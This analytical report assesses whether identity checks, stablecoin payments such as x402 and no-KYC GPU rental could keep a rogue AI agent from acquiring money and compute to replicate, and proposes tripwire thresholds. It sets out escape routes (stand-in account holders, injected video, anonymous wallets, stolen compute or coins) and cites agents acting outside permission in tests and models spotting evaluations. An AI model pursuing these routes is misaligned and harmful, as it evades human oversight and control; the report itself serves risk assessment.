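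Criminal groups already combine the two routes. The group in the October 2025 Hong Kong case could pass identity checks with altered images, but it still relied on real people to receive the money. It moved money from its fraudulent accounts to 18 "stooge" accounts, whose holders let the group use them. Of the 22 people arrested, 15 were stooge account holders, according to the South China Morning Post. Police said the case involved more than HK$190 million, about US$24 million.

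The defendant in the ABN AMRO case said he had only sold images of himself. According to NL Times' *Amsterdam man opened nearly 50 bank accounts*, he told the court that he answered a TikTok post offering easy work, and that a man called "Mick" asked for photos and videos in exchange for cryptocurrency. The court convicted him, so his story is poor evidence of what happened. But an agent could try to copy the arrangement he described, since the buyer and seller would never have to meet.

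Agents can also look for people on websites such as RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026 and lets AI agents hire people for tasks in the physical world. This makes a stand-in easier to find than in 2023, when GPT-4 had to use an ordinary odd-jobs site to get help with a CAPTCHA. But the marketplace's existence is weak evidence about identity checks, because a person who will deliver a parcel for an agent may refuse to lend it a passport, and the site may remove such requests.

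Completed jobs would be much stronger evidence. Marketplaces could report how many requests for identity checks they removed, how many people had accepted them and what the buyers offered. Evaluators should keep these figures separate from deepfake cases and would also need to know who placed each request, since a human criminal can use an agent to recruit people while remaining in charge.

### How much an account adds to the cost

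Whether the price of an account stops an agent depends on how much the agent can do with the account before the provider closes it. If the agent can spend $2,000 through a $100 account before closure, buying the account adds 5 percent to that spending. This would be a minor expense for an operation that could otherwise cover its costs.

The added cost depends heavily on how quickly the provider closes the account. If the provider closes it after $200 of spending instead of $2,000, the same $100 adds 50 percent instead of 5 percent. A stricter check at sign-up that doubled the price would raise the added cost in the $2,000 case only to 10 percent. Failed purchases also increase the added cost.

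The April 2025 case in Hong Kong gives a rough idea of how much money can move through a false account. Police said the group had laundered more than HK$1 million (US$128,900) through 30 accounts, or about US$4,300 per account. A $100 purchase price would be a little over 2 percent of that. The amounts may have varied widely between accounts, and a bank might treat payments to a cloud provider differently from transfers between criminals. The buyer would also still need to obtain the US$4,300, because the purchase price covers only the account.

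## How much money and computing power can an agent get without an identity check?

An AI agent can hold and spend money without an account in anyone's name. It needs a cryptocurrency wallet that it controls, somebody who pays into the wallet and sellers who accept the currency. Since May 2025 several companies have built payment systems of this kind for software, and a few sellers of computing power now accept payments through them. The technology works, but it is much less clear how much computing power an agent could buy with it.

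### How software pays without an account

A self-held wallet consists of a secret number, called a private key, and an address that software derives from it. A program can generate both by itself in a moment. A blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, records how much money each address holds but not the owner's name. Anyone who has the private key can spend the money.

Bitcoin's price changes too much for small purchases priced in dollars, so agents mostly use stablecoins, which are tokens that the issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually a dollar each. The most widely used protocol for agent payments is x402. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain research company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) found that 99.6 percent of the value paid through x402 was in USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by the company Circle.

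The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402 in May 2025. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a reply code that the designers of the web's main protocol set aside in 1997 and that almost nobody used, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026). A purchase takes five steps:

1. The agent asks a server for something, such as a search result or an hour on a machine.
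2. The server replies with code 402, a price, an address to pay and the coins it accepts.
3. The agent signs an authorisation for that amount with its private key and sends the request again with the signature attached.
4. A third party called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
5. The server delivers what the agent asked for.

None of these steps requires a name, a password or a card. Cloudflare's *Agentic Payments* lists an account, a payment method and an access key as what an agent usually needs to pay for a service. Very small payments also become practical. The fee on a three-cent card payment could exceed three cents, while a USDC transfer on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built, costs less than one cent.

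### Where identity comes back in

Circle can freeze USDC at any address, which stops the holder from moving it. It can do this without knowing the holder's name, but someone has to tell it which address to freeze. The Bitcoin publication TFTC points out that payments promoted as permissionless depend on both Circle and Coinbase, which controls Base. A researcher at the investment firm Keyrock has warned that almost total dependence on one issuer is a risk to the whole system, according to Bitcoinist's *Crypto Payments Go Autonomous As AI Agents Execute 176M Transactions*. That dependence also helps anyone trying to stop a rogue agent.

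Facilitators are another point of control. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that one facilitator relayed 63.5 percent of x402 payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. That facilitator could refuse to relay payments from a listed address, but the agent might find another facilitator or a seller that accepts a direct transfer. It may also be hard to find out whom to ask to refuse the payments. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) traced nine in ten of August's payments on Base to 20 wallets with a single source of funds, but could not identify the owner.

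These controls work only after somebody has connected an address with an agent that should not be running. Hodge explains that the usual monitoring might miss such an agent because its payments are too small to trigger most limits on value and far too numerous for limits on number to work. There is also no natural point at which to hold a payment for review, because no human approves each one. Owners can list their agents in public registries, but most don't, and nobody verifies the claims of those who do.

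Exchanges check a customer's identity when the customer converts between cryptocurrency and ordinary money. An agent that earns stablecoins and pays for its servers with them never has to convert. The company renting out the servers probably will, because it has to pay wages and electricity bills, but its exchange will check the company's identity, not the agent's.

### Payment schemes that keep a principal

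Other agent payment schemes are designed to keep a person behind each purchase. Google's AP2 lets a seller verify that a user authorised the agent's purchase. ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, lets a user buy from merchants within a conversation with an AI assistant. Visa and Mastercard are working on their own schemes, according to wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*. To pay by card, an agent with nobody behind it would still need to get past the issuing bank's identity check or take over a customer's card.

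A payment protocol's name does not always show whether anyone has checked an identity. Splunk's *The Agent Economy* describes x402, AP2 and ACP as layers that companies can combine, so a payment through x402 could also carry proof of the user's consent. The article warns that if an attacker has planted instructions in text the agent read, this proof can be technically valid even though the user did not want the payment. An assessor who counts growth in "agent payments" as one trend would mix purchases with and without a verified principal.

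### How much of the activity is real

Promoters of x402 often quote the number of payments. According to wallstreet-online, there had been about 1,500 in total by mid-2025. A year later, the total was well over a hundred million. The counts below differ in which blockchains and payments they include.

| Count | Period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyrock | May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | over $73 million |
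| Ling and colleagues, Base only | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Hodge, three blockchains | May 2025 to about September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Chainalysis, all blockchains | Up to September 2026 | over 165 million | over $50 million |
| Bitquery, five blockchains | August 2026 alone | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |

The Keyrock figures come from a summary by the security company OpenZeppelin (2026), and the figures from Chainalysis, another blockchain research company, come from FintecDaily. The counts are hard to reconcile. Chainalysis counted 138 million payments on Base by September, barely more than Ling and colleagues had counted by June, yet Bitquery found 9.7 million on Base in August alone.

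Part of the reason is that, as *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains, an x402 payment looks the same on a blockchain as any other USDC transfer that the payer signs and somebody else submits. Bitquery's $2.59 billion includes all transfers of that type, and 88 percent of the money went through one contract that moves coins between blockchains. Ling and colleagues counted only transfers that known x402 facilitators had relayed.

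Some published figures for payments by AI agents are hard to believe. iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026) reports 75 million payments worth $24 million in 30 days. But iProUP's *Agentes de IA hicieron 66,3 millones de pagos con stablecoins* cites data from the analytics company Token Terminal showing 8.7 million payments worth about $368,000 in the busiest week of the year. Four such weeks would total about $1.5 million.

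A larger problem is that fake payments cost sellers almost nothing. The facilitator usually pays the network fee, so a seller can pay itself millions of times and get its money back. Sellers have a reason to do this because public rankings sort services by number of payments. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $356,000 in fees, which the facilitators would pay.

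To find out how many payments were genuine, they traced where each wallet's money came from and where it went afterwards, then sorted the payments into three groups:

| Group | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group of wallets | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: payer and seller belong to the same linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | 16.8% |
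| Unattributed: no known link between payer and seller | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets made about 27 million of the fictitious payments to themselves in November 2025, then all stopped within two seconds of each other. Between October and November, payments rose steeply while the number of paying wallets fell from 175,234 to 118,764. The largest lasting drop in payments began on 1 January 2026, the day the main facilitator started charging for each payment. Speculation also added to the early totals, as the first surge, in October 2025, followed the launch of a token that people could create by making x402 payments.

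Internal payments are not necessarily fake, since a company that holds wallets for many customers could produce the same pattern. Ling and colleagues do not claim to know whether the payments are fake. They conclude that genuine independent trade on Base was worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only payments to sellers in the main public catalogue with no detectable link to the payer, while the upper figure includes everything they could not prove fictitious.

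Hodge used a simpler filter that removed payments to self, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.6 million, of which between 0.6 and 7.5 percent seemed to come from AI agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025. He estimates that agents now spend $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

His test counts a wallet as possibly an agent's only if its average payment is below a dollar, so it would miss some of the purchases that matter most here. An agent that rented one high-end AI chip by the day could easily pay $50 at a time. Payments of a dollar or more account for 95 percent of the value on Base, according to Chainalysis figures that TFTC reports, and nobody seems to have established how many of them agents made.

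There are also far fewer sellers than the catalogues suggest. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 listings on Base, but these led to only 811 payment addresses. Of those addresses, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned $10 or more. Just over half of the servers in the catalogue still replied with a price. Bitquery looked beyond the catalogue and found about 1,300 sellers on Base that received ten or more payments in July 2026. Roughly three quarters of those sellers were still trading in August.

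Low adoption is only weak evidence that an agent could not support itself this way, because the totals would stay small if most people had no reason to buy servers with stablecoins, even if such purchases worked. The payments do seem to have become easier to make. Chainalysis found that the median time between someone first funding a wallet and its first x402 payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests that people now set up wallets just to make these payments.

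### What the money can buy

A better measure for a replication assessment is how much computing power an agent could rent without an identity check, for how long, and at what premium over the ordinary price. Only computing power that can run the agent's own model should count. Payment totals are a poor guide to this, as the bounds from Ling and colleagues show. At $2.15 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a chip that companies commonly use to run large models, the lower bound would have paid for about 13 chips over the 280 days of their study and the upper bound for about 1,400.

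The largest category in the Chainalysis data is inference, which means paying for answers from a model that someone else runs. Most agents that pay through x402 do not rent machines. FintecDaily gives typical prices of two cents for a question and eight cents for a piece of code. An agent built on a publicly available model could keep running by buying inference, since other companies already run copies of that model, but it would depend on sellers who can read its requests and cut it off. An agent whose weights were stolen from a developer would need machines of its own, because buying inference would require giving the seller the weights.

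A few sellers do offer machines. prim.sh advertises servers that a customer can rent by the second through x402, with the payment receipt as the only proof of ownership. io.net launched a service that lets agents rent H100s and similar chips for USDC without a know-your-customer check, according to BlockEden.xyz's *io.net Agent Cloud* (2026), an article on an industry blog. ClawKit's *x402-compute* describes an add-on that lets the open-source agent OpenClaw rent servers and AI chips for USDC. These descriptions come from sellers and promoters, and they show that the offers exist but not how many machines are available.

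The size of an agent's model determines whether it could run on such machines. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 100 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100. The table gives the cost of a month (730 hours) at advertised prices. No reliable price for H100s without an identity check seems to be public, so the last two rows use ordinary market prices from Nanos, Nishball and Patel's *GPU.net* and Hyperbolic's *High-Performance GPU Infrastructure*.

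| Machine | Price per hour | Cost per month | What it could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest server at prim.sh | $0.007 | $5 | The agent's software, with inference bought elsewhere |
| One A10 chip at prim.sh | $1.10 | $803 | A compressed model of about 30 billion parameters |
| Two H100s at the price Nanos and colleagues found | $4.30 | $3,139 | A model of about 100 billion parameters |
| Eight H100s at Hyperbolic | $25.52 | $18,630 | A model of several hundred billion parameters |

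The A10 at prim.sh costs about 15 percent more per gigabyte of memory than an H100 at Hyperbolic. The H100 is also several times faster, so the A10's premium for the same work is considerably higher. But other sellers advertise a discount rather than a premium. According to BlockEden.xyz, an H100 costs $1.20 to $1.80 an hour on Akash, a marketplace where owners of machines bid for jobs, and $4.50 or more on Amazon's cloud service. io.net claims discounts of up to 70 percent.

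Advertised prices may understate what an agent would pay for computing power, because working machines can be hard to get. Nanos and colleagues, who review cloud providers for the research firm SemiAnalysis, tested GPU.net, a marketplace that claimed access to 121,000 chips. They got a booking error for every H100 and H200 of the faster type. They were able to rent one slower H100 and a machine with two less powerful chips, but one of the two machines lacked the driver software it needed. If an agent could use only half the hours it paid for, a price of $2.15 per hour would become $4.30 per usable hour, 35 percent more than Hyperbolic charges.

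Some sellers ask for identity only when a customer's account passes a certain size. The rental company GPUFlow writes that one large provider accepts cryptocurrency and makes identity checks optional below certain account limits. Such limits would restrict a large operation much more than a single copy of an agent, unless many sellers had similar limits and didn't share customer information.

Researchers could measure this directly, and more easily than they can test a bank, because a buyer who is never asked for a name doesn't have to give a false one. An evaluator could fund a wallet, try to rent enough chips for a model of a given size, and keep them for a month. The evaluator would record how many chips the sellers delivered, how often the machines failed, how much could be spent before anybody asked for identification, and the cost per hour of actual work. No public study of this kind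 appears to exist.

### Agents that pay their own way

Some developers want agents to cover their own costs. The best-known project may be Conway, which its founder, Sigil Wen, presented in February 2026 as an "automaton". According to TBPN Digest (2026), it is open-source software that gives an AI model a wallet and lets it rent servers, buy web addresses, publish applications and pay for its own inference, without a human signing each step. It can also edit its own code. These are the founder's claims, and they don't include evidence that any copy has earned more than it spent.

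A person still starts each of these agents and puts the first money in its wallet. That person may have consented to everything the agent does, but no seller has verified their identity, and the agent could keep running after they lost interest. If it earned enough, it would have acquired resources without passing any identity check, honestly or by deception.

Earning enough through x402 alone looks difficult. The median seller on Base took in $2.50 in August 2026, according to Bitquery, while the smallest server at prim.sh costs about $5 a month. The median is low partly because most sellers are short-lived experiments, but nearly all of the 95 busiest sellers in July were still trading a month later. Even so, only 97 sellers in the catalogue that Ling and colleagues studied had ever earned $100 or more, and $100 pays for less than four days of an A10.

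An agent could earn stablecoins elsewhere, for example by trading, by working for people who pay in cryptocurrency, or by fraud. If it made $10,000 a month and needed two H100s for each copy of its model, it could keep three copies running at $2.15 per GPU per hour. If buying without an identity check doubled the price, it could keep only one running, with about $3,700 left over. That premium would slow the agent down considerably without stopping it. An agent that earned $1,000 a month could not afford a single copy at either price.

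### What if the agent simply takes what it needs?

An agent that can break into other people's computers needs no account, wallet or customers to get computing power. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) showed AI models copying themselves by hacking in a test setting. Agents from AI laboratories also reached outside systems without permission during tests that year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* found that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. If stealing computing power is this close to practical, watching banks and payment systems could seem irrelevant.

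People who still think identity checks matter reply that it is hard to steal large amounts of computing power. Machines that can run a large model are expensive, and their owners usually notice when something else is using them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) supports this for early 2026. It says that agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

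That evidence has limits. METR assessed four companies between 16 February and 16 March 2026, and any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. An AI company also has far more chips to steal, and more people who know what a rogue agent looks like, than most places an agent might go, such as a neglected server at a small business.

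A better reason to think that renting matters is that an agent can probably keep a rented machine longer than a stolen one, because owners want their machines back and cloud providers want to keep paying customers. Suppose an agent wants to keep 100 machines running. If owners recover a stolen machine after ten days on average, the agent has to break into ten new ones every day. If providers shut down a rented machine after 200 days on average, it has to rent one new machine every two days.

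Theft could still work. If each copy took over more than one new machine before the owner of its current machine removed it, the number of copies would grow even though none lasted long. Ordinary computer worms have spread this way. The outcome would then depend on whether defenders could fix weaknesses faster than the agent found new ones, which identity checks do not affect.

Theft also gives victims a reason to investigate, and a pattern of similar break-ins may bring in the police and security companies. An agent that pays its bills avoids this attention. METR found that agents were much weaker at tasks that required stealth or anticipating an opponent than at ordinary engineering. The visibility of theft helps defenders only if someone responds, though, and small thefts of computing power often go unnoticed or unreported.

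Together, these replies are convincing for an operation that needs many machines for months, at least against agents with the abilities METR saw in early 2026, but weak for one that needs a few machines for a week. They also treat theft and payment as alternatives, although an agent could pay with stolen money. If it stole stablecoins once and Circle did not freeze them in time, it could rent servers from a provider that had no complaint against it. $20,000 in stolen coins would pay for two H100s for about six months at $2.15 an hour each. If no seller accepted the coins, the agent could not easily turn them into computing power.

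## What would show that identity checks are becoming stronger?

A watch list that contains only signs of failure can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list has twelve independent signs. Each has a 50 percent chance of appearing if mainstream identity checks stop fewer than half of an agent's unbacked attempts, and a 25 percent chance if they stop at least half. Each sign that appears doubles the odds that the checks stop fewer than half, but about three of the twelve would appear even if that were false. An assessor who started at 20 percent and counted only those three would end at 67 percent. Each missing sign should cut the odds by a third, so counting the other nine as well would lower the estimate to about 5 percent.

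The best evidence that identity checks are becoming stronger would be a falling success rate for leading agents in repeated tests against the checks that banks currently use. A new law or product is weak evidence until somebody shows that providers stop more false applications because of it. Finding no signs that checks are failing is not enough, because perhaps nobody looked. The news is also more likely to report that a bank accepted a deepfake than that it rejected one. Assessors therefore need to choose some signs of improvement in advance and judge them as strictly as signs of failure.

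### Detecting injected video

Injection detection looks for evidence that a video did not come from the applicant's camera. It matters more for stopping AI agents than human fraudsters, because a person can hold a photograph up to a camera, while an agent without a body or a human helper can only send data. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics also consider injection easier to repeat in large numbers than attacks in front of the camera, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*.

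In July 2026, the 2024 European specification was still the only one in use for showing that a product resists injection. An international standard based on it, ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, was a working draft with several rounds of review and voting still to come. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* recommends authenticating the camera and analysing incoming video for signs of forgery. Cameras could sign their footage cryptographically, but Biometric Update reports that experts don't expect this to become mandatory soon, and many consumer cameras remain unprotected.

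A provider that meets the standards could still let an agent through. NIST requires remote liveness checks to accept fewer than 7 percent of impostor attacks shown to the camera in testing. At 7 percent, ten independent attempts would have about a 52 percent chance of at least one success. Laboratories also test with the attacks they know about, and generated video may improve before the next test. But NIST requires regular independent testing and public results, so assessors could see whether providers were accepting a smaller share of attacks over time.

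The number of attacks is a poor substitute for those rates. Biometric Update and the research firm Goode Intelligence forecast that injection attempts will grow from 122 million in 2026 to more than 301 million in 2028, with more than 4 billion detection checks a year. They sell the report that contains the forecast. More detection checks would show that more providers had installed the technology, but not how often it worked.

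### Signed documents and digital wallets

A cryptographic signature can show that a government issued a document and that nobody has altered it since. The issuer signs the data with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if even one letter has changed. An agent that can produce a convincing picture of a passport still cannot produce a valid signature without the issuer's key. But a stolen document has a valid signature too, so the provider must also confirm that the person presenting it is its holder.

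The European Union's digital identity wallet is a free phone app that stores signed credentials and lets the holder prove one fact, such as being over 18, without showing the whole document. Member states must issue it at the "high" level of assurance, which requires a robust check of the holder's identity, according to The Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026). Each member state has to offer a wallet by 24 December 2026. Banks, telephone companies and businesses in several other sectors must accept it a year later, according to Mondaq's *The European Digital Identity Wallet Now Has A Timetable*.

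Most EU countries will miss the first deadline for digital identity wallets. In September, only three of the 27 had delivered one, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026) reported a month later that Italy, Greece and Denmark said they could launch on time, six countries had test versions, 17 were still working on theirs and Bulgaria said it would be late. On 2 December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reported a Latvian official's view that practically no country would meet the deadline. The Czech wallet is not due until the end of 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Wultra-led consortium wins Czech EUDI Wallet concession*.

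These reports may differ partly because a country can release an app before anyone certifies it. The European Commission's list showed no certified national wallets in November, according to Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties*. Jon Ølnes of the identity vendor Signicat thought the formal requirements might take until late 2027 to meet.

Launching the wallet would not by itself stop an agent, because using it is voluntary. Banks will probably keep another way to apply, and an agent could choose that one. The wallet could still help if honest customers adopted it. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications, 20 of them false, and 8,000 honest applicants use wallets. The false applications are then 1 in 100 of the remaining 2,000, compared with 1 in 500 of the total, and staff can examine that smaller group more closely. The share of new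 accounts opened through wallets would be a better sign than the number of apps released, provided that banks also tightened the other route.

Wallets also make mistakes at enrolment more serious. If an impostor obtained a wallet in another person's name, many services might accept it without examining a passport or face again. The signature certificates that the Spanish suspect allegedly sought carry a similar risk. Coverage is also limited, because a company that isn't registered in a member state cannot sign up to check wallets, even if it has European customers, according to Biometric Update.

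### Proof that the applicant is a person

A proof-of-personhood credential shows that its holder is human and has not already obtained one from the same issuer, without giving the holder's name. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, issues them after photographing a person's irises, and says millions of people have one. An AI agent would need a human to attend the scan for it.

The credential could be most useful where sign-up checks are now weakest. If GitHub had required a different person's credential for each account, the agent that invented several people in July 2026 would have needed several real people. One stand-in could no longer open 100 accounts for an agent. But people can sell or lend their credentials, and a bank can't accept an anonymous one where the law requires it to know the customer's name. Assessors could look for large email, software and hosting services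 that require a credential from every user, and track how much it costs to borrow one.

### Checks after the account opens

A bank can keep checking a customer by watching for unusual payments, comparing new accounts with known false ones, or asking for another selfie before a large transfer. Repeated checks help against deepfakes and stand-ins, because someone who passed the first check for an agent may not be available for the next. They also limit how much the agent can spend before the bank closes the account.

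Companies are investing in such checks. Biometric Update reports that Visa agreed to pay $2.4 billion for BioCatch, which looks for fraud in how customers behave online. Dan Holmes of Feedzai, which also sells fraud detection, expects continuous checks to become "a de facto requirement for banks", according to Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification*. The US guidelines already include a simpler safeguard. NIST requires identity services to notify the applicant at a validated address, so a victim of identity theft may learn about the false application and dispute it.

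Continuous checks, like checks on how an applicant filled in a form, could become less useful as more customers use agents. They can also inconvenience honest customers, which gives banks a reason to keep them lenient. Banks could show progress by publishing how long false accounts last and how many they close before any money leaves. NIST's revised guidelines added recommended measures for continuous evaluation, which could supply some of this data.

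### Laws that extend the checks

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require cloud providers to verify large customers, keep records and report high-risk customers. In a footnote, Egan and Heim considered an AI model that acts like a computer worm and seeks more computing power to copy itself. They wanted providers to ensure that whoever rents the machines is a legitimate legal entity.

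The proposed scheme would probably miss a small agent, because it would apply only above a threshold of total computation. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 used 10^26 operations as its threshold for reporting most large training runs. Two H100 chips, each performing about 10^15 operations a second, would complete about 5 × 10^21 in a month, roughly one twenty-thousandth of that threshold. The threshold makes sense for the proposal's main purpose, finding companies that train the most advanced models, but an agent can run on far less computation.

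The US Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024 was broader in that it covered server rentals of any size. It would have required US providers to identify foreign customers who rented servers and to report those who trained very large models. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The identity checks still had a legal basis, because an order from January 2021 had separately called for them. A final rule that covered small rentals and domestic customers would be a strong sign of improvement. Heim and colleagues suggested adding domestic customers, but only those using computing power on the scale of the most advanced AI.

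Stablecoin rules affect an agent's access to money. The GENIUS Act, which the United States passed in July 2025, makes stablecoin issuers subject to anti-money-laundering law. They must identify their customers and be able to freeze coins when the law requires it. The act takes effect by 18 January 2027. An issuer's direct customers are mainly those who buy coins from it or redeem them, so an agent that receives coins from another wallet may never face an identity check. Freezing is the greater threat to such an agent, and the time between a report of a rogue agent and the freezing of its coins would show how well this works.

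From July 2027, the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation will bar cryptocurrency firms from keeping anonymous accounts or accounts that hide transactions, but it won't ban wallets that people hold themselves. The regulation would therefore do little to stop an agent that pays for its servers directly in stablecoins.

Since 18 November 2025, Companies House has required new directors in the United Kingdom to verify their identity. ANNA Money's agent registered its company three months before that, so a repeat of the test would now need a verified director. The rule makes it harder to create a company with no real person behind it, but it doesn't ensure that anyone supervises the company, because a verified director can be a stand-in who knows little about the business. The United States moved in the opposite direction in March 2025, when the Treasury exempted domestic companies from a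 requirement to report their owners to the government.

### Identifying the agent itself

Existing technical protocols do only part of what "Know Your Agent" rules would require. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that these protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a register that ties each AI system to at least one identified legal person. Software would check the agent's actions against legal terms while the agent worked, and the responsible person could revoke the agent's authority.

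*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the "A-corp", a new kind of company run by AI systems and owned by identifiable humans. It could hold property and sign contracts, but only if each action carried the company's digital certificate. A cloud provider could check the certificate and trace a rental to the owners. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that, despite the certificate, an AI manager whose aims differed from the owners' could divert the company's resources. The listed owner could also be a stand-in.

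Registration binds only agents that choose to register, and an agent with nobody behind it has no reason to do so. However, services can refuse unregistered agents. Blycha and colleagues argue that organisations should admit only registered agents, and discuss making registration a condition of taking part in the economy. Arbel and colleagues also think voluntary adoption would not be enough, and consider legal mandates.

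Agent registration works well where only software can be the customer, such as a service that agents call directly. It is weaker at an ordinary sign-up page, because an unregistered agent can claim to be human. To refuse that agent, the provider must demand proof from human applicants too, so registration can add to wallets, personhood credentials and liveness checks but cannot replace them. The number of registered agents would therefore be a poor sign of progress. Better signs would be how many large providers refuse unregistered agents, and how often an unregistered agent gets in when evaluators test those providers.

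### When activity moves to places that don't check

Displacement occurs when a stronger check in one place sends activity to another. Heim and colleagues warned that AI work could move to countries with looser oversight unless many governments adopted similar rules. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* describes a similar divide within finance and predicts that experiments with agents will begin on blockchain-based services, because traditional institutions run customer checks on new counterparties.

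The effect can be large because an agent needs only one route to work. Suppose its chance of getting computing power is *b* through a bank account and *u* through sellers that don't ask for identification. If the two are independent, its chance of succeeding by at least one route is 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *u*). The table uses invented values.

| Situation | Through a bank account | Without an identity check | By at least one route |
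|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Banks improve their checks | 10% | 80% | 82% |
| Banks improve, and more sellers ask for no identity | 10% | 90% | 91% |

In the last row, the agent's overall chance of success rises slightly, but an assessor who watched only banks would see a major improvement. The banks' stronger checks would still reduce ordinary fraud and might stop an agent that needed a bank account for something else.

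Stronger identity checks do not always push all of the activity to sellers that ask for no identity, because those sellers may have few working machines or charge more. Activity that does move to a few such sellers could also be easier to monitor. Researchers could measure the shift by having the same agent try to buy computing power from sellers that check identity and sellers that don't, before and after banks tighten their checks, and recording how much it obtains from each and what it pays.

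Stricter rules for banks and cloud providers would not cover computers that nobody rents out. Blycha and colleagues, citing research that Anthropic published in October 2026, write that AI models may soon be able to replicate without access to data centres. If so, customer checks at cloud providers would matter less.

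## Which thresholds should count as tripwires, and where do they stand now?

Four signs are specific enough to serve as tripwires: a pass on a production-grade liveness check, a confirmed unbacked account opening, a fall in the price of verified accounts, and a stated amount of computing power that an agent can buy without identifying itself. The thresholds below are proposals that no developer or regulator appears to have adopted. Each sign has a lower threshold, which calls for a closer look, and a higher one, which triggers the response the assessor promised in advance.

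| Sign | Closer look | Promised response | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on a production-grade liveness check | 3 in 60 attempts | 6 in 60 attempts | No reading; the published test uses a simple system |
| Confirmed unbacked opening at a bank, exchange or large cloud provider | One application that passes the identity check before the provider stops it | One account that the agent used | No public case; the nearest is the invented people on GitHub in July 2026 |
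| Price of verified bank and exchange accounts | 30% below the previous year's average | 50% below it for three months | No reading, because no suitable index exists |
| Computing power bought without identification | Two H100 chips for 30 days | Eight H100 chips for 30 days, at no more than twice the usual price | No reading; sellers advertise such chips, but no month-long test purchase is public |

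As far as public evidence shows, none of the four signs has reached its higher level. This is weak reassurance, because nobody has published a suitable measurement for three of them.

| Sign | Who would report it | How often | Expected lead time | Likeliest false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness check | An evaluator working with vendors | Every three months | From eight months to none, depending on how fast agents improve | An unusually weak product |
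| Account opening | The provider, or someone with the agent's logs | When a case comes out, with a search every three months | None for the first account, perhaps months before such accounts are common | An account that an agent opened for a consenting customer |
| Account prices | A research index with test purchases | Monthly | Perhaps several months, if fraudsters adopt a method before agents do | More people selling their own accounts |
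| Computing power | An evaluator with a funded wallet | Every three months | None for an agent that already has money | An advertisement for chips that the seller can't deliver |

### Reasons for the numbers

The liveness test would consist of 60 attempts, 20 at each of three vendors. The higher level corresponds to a success rate of 10 percent. At that rate, an agent would have about an 88 percent chance of at least one pass in 20 independent attempts. The rate would still have to double more than twice before most attempts succeeded, which leaves some time to respond. Success rates for whole applications would be lower, since providers also run other checks.

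Three passes would rarely happen by luck. A check that stops 99 percent of attempts would let three or more through in only about 2 percent of such tests. An agent with a true success rate of 10 percent would pass at least three times in about 95 percent of tests, but at least six times in only about 56 percent. Evaluators who see three, four or five passes should therefore repeat the test soon instead of waiting for the next round.

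No published result shows where this threshold stands now. In the RepliBench task on identity checks, the agent faces what the UK AI Security Institute calls a "simple" know-your-customer system. A future run in which no agent passes would also need careful interpretation, because Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

One confirmed account is enough for the higher level because outsiders will probably miss most cases. If they learn of only one in 20 unbacked accounts, agents will on average have opened about 20 by the time the first becomes public. The lower level covers near misses, which only the provider can see. The GitHub accounts reach neither level because GitHub is not a bank, an exchange or a large cloud provider.

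The price thresholds of 30 and 50 percent are based on two calculations. In the Cambridge data, changes in demand around elections moved the average price of a text-message confirmation by 12 to 15 percent, so a 30 percent fall would be at least twice as large. If sellers' costs per attempt stay the same and competition forces them to pass savings on to buyers, a 50 percent fall means that the share of attempts that succeed has roughly doubled. Test purchases have to confirm that the accounts still work as well as before, since a lower price might only reflect lower quality.

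Two H100 GPUs can run a model of about 100 billion parameters, and eight can run one of several hundred billion. Thirty days should cover a billing cycle, when a seller may review a new customer. The price limit matters because an agent that earns $10,000 a month could run three copies of the smaller model, but only one if the price doubled.

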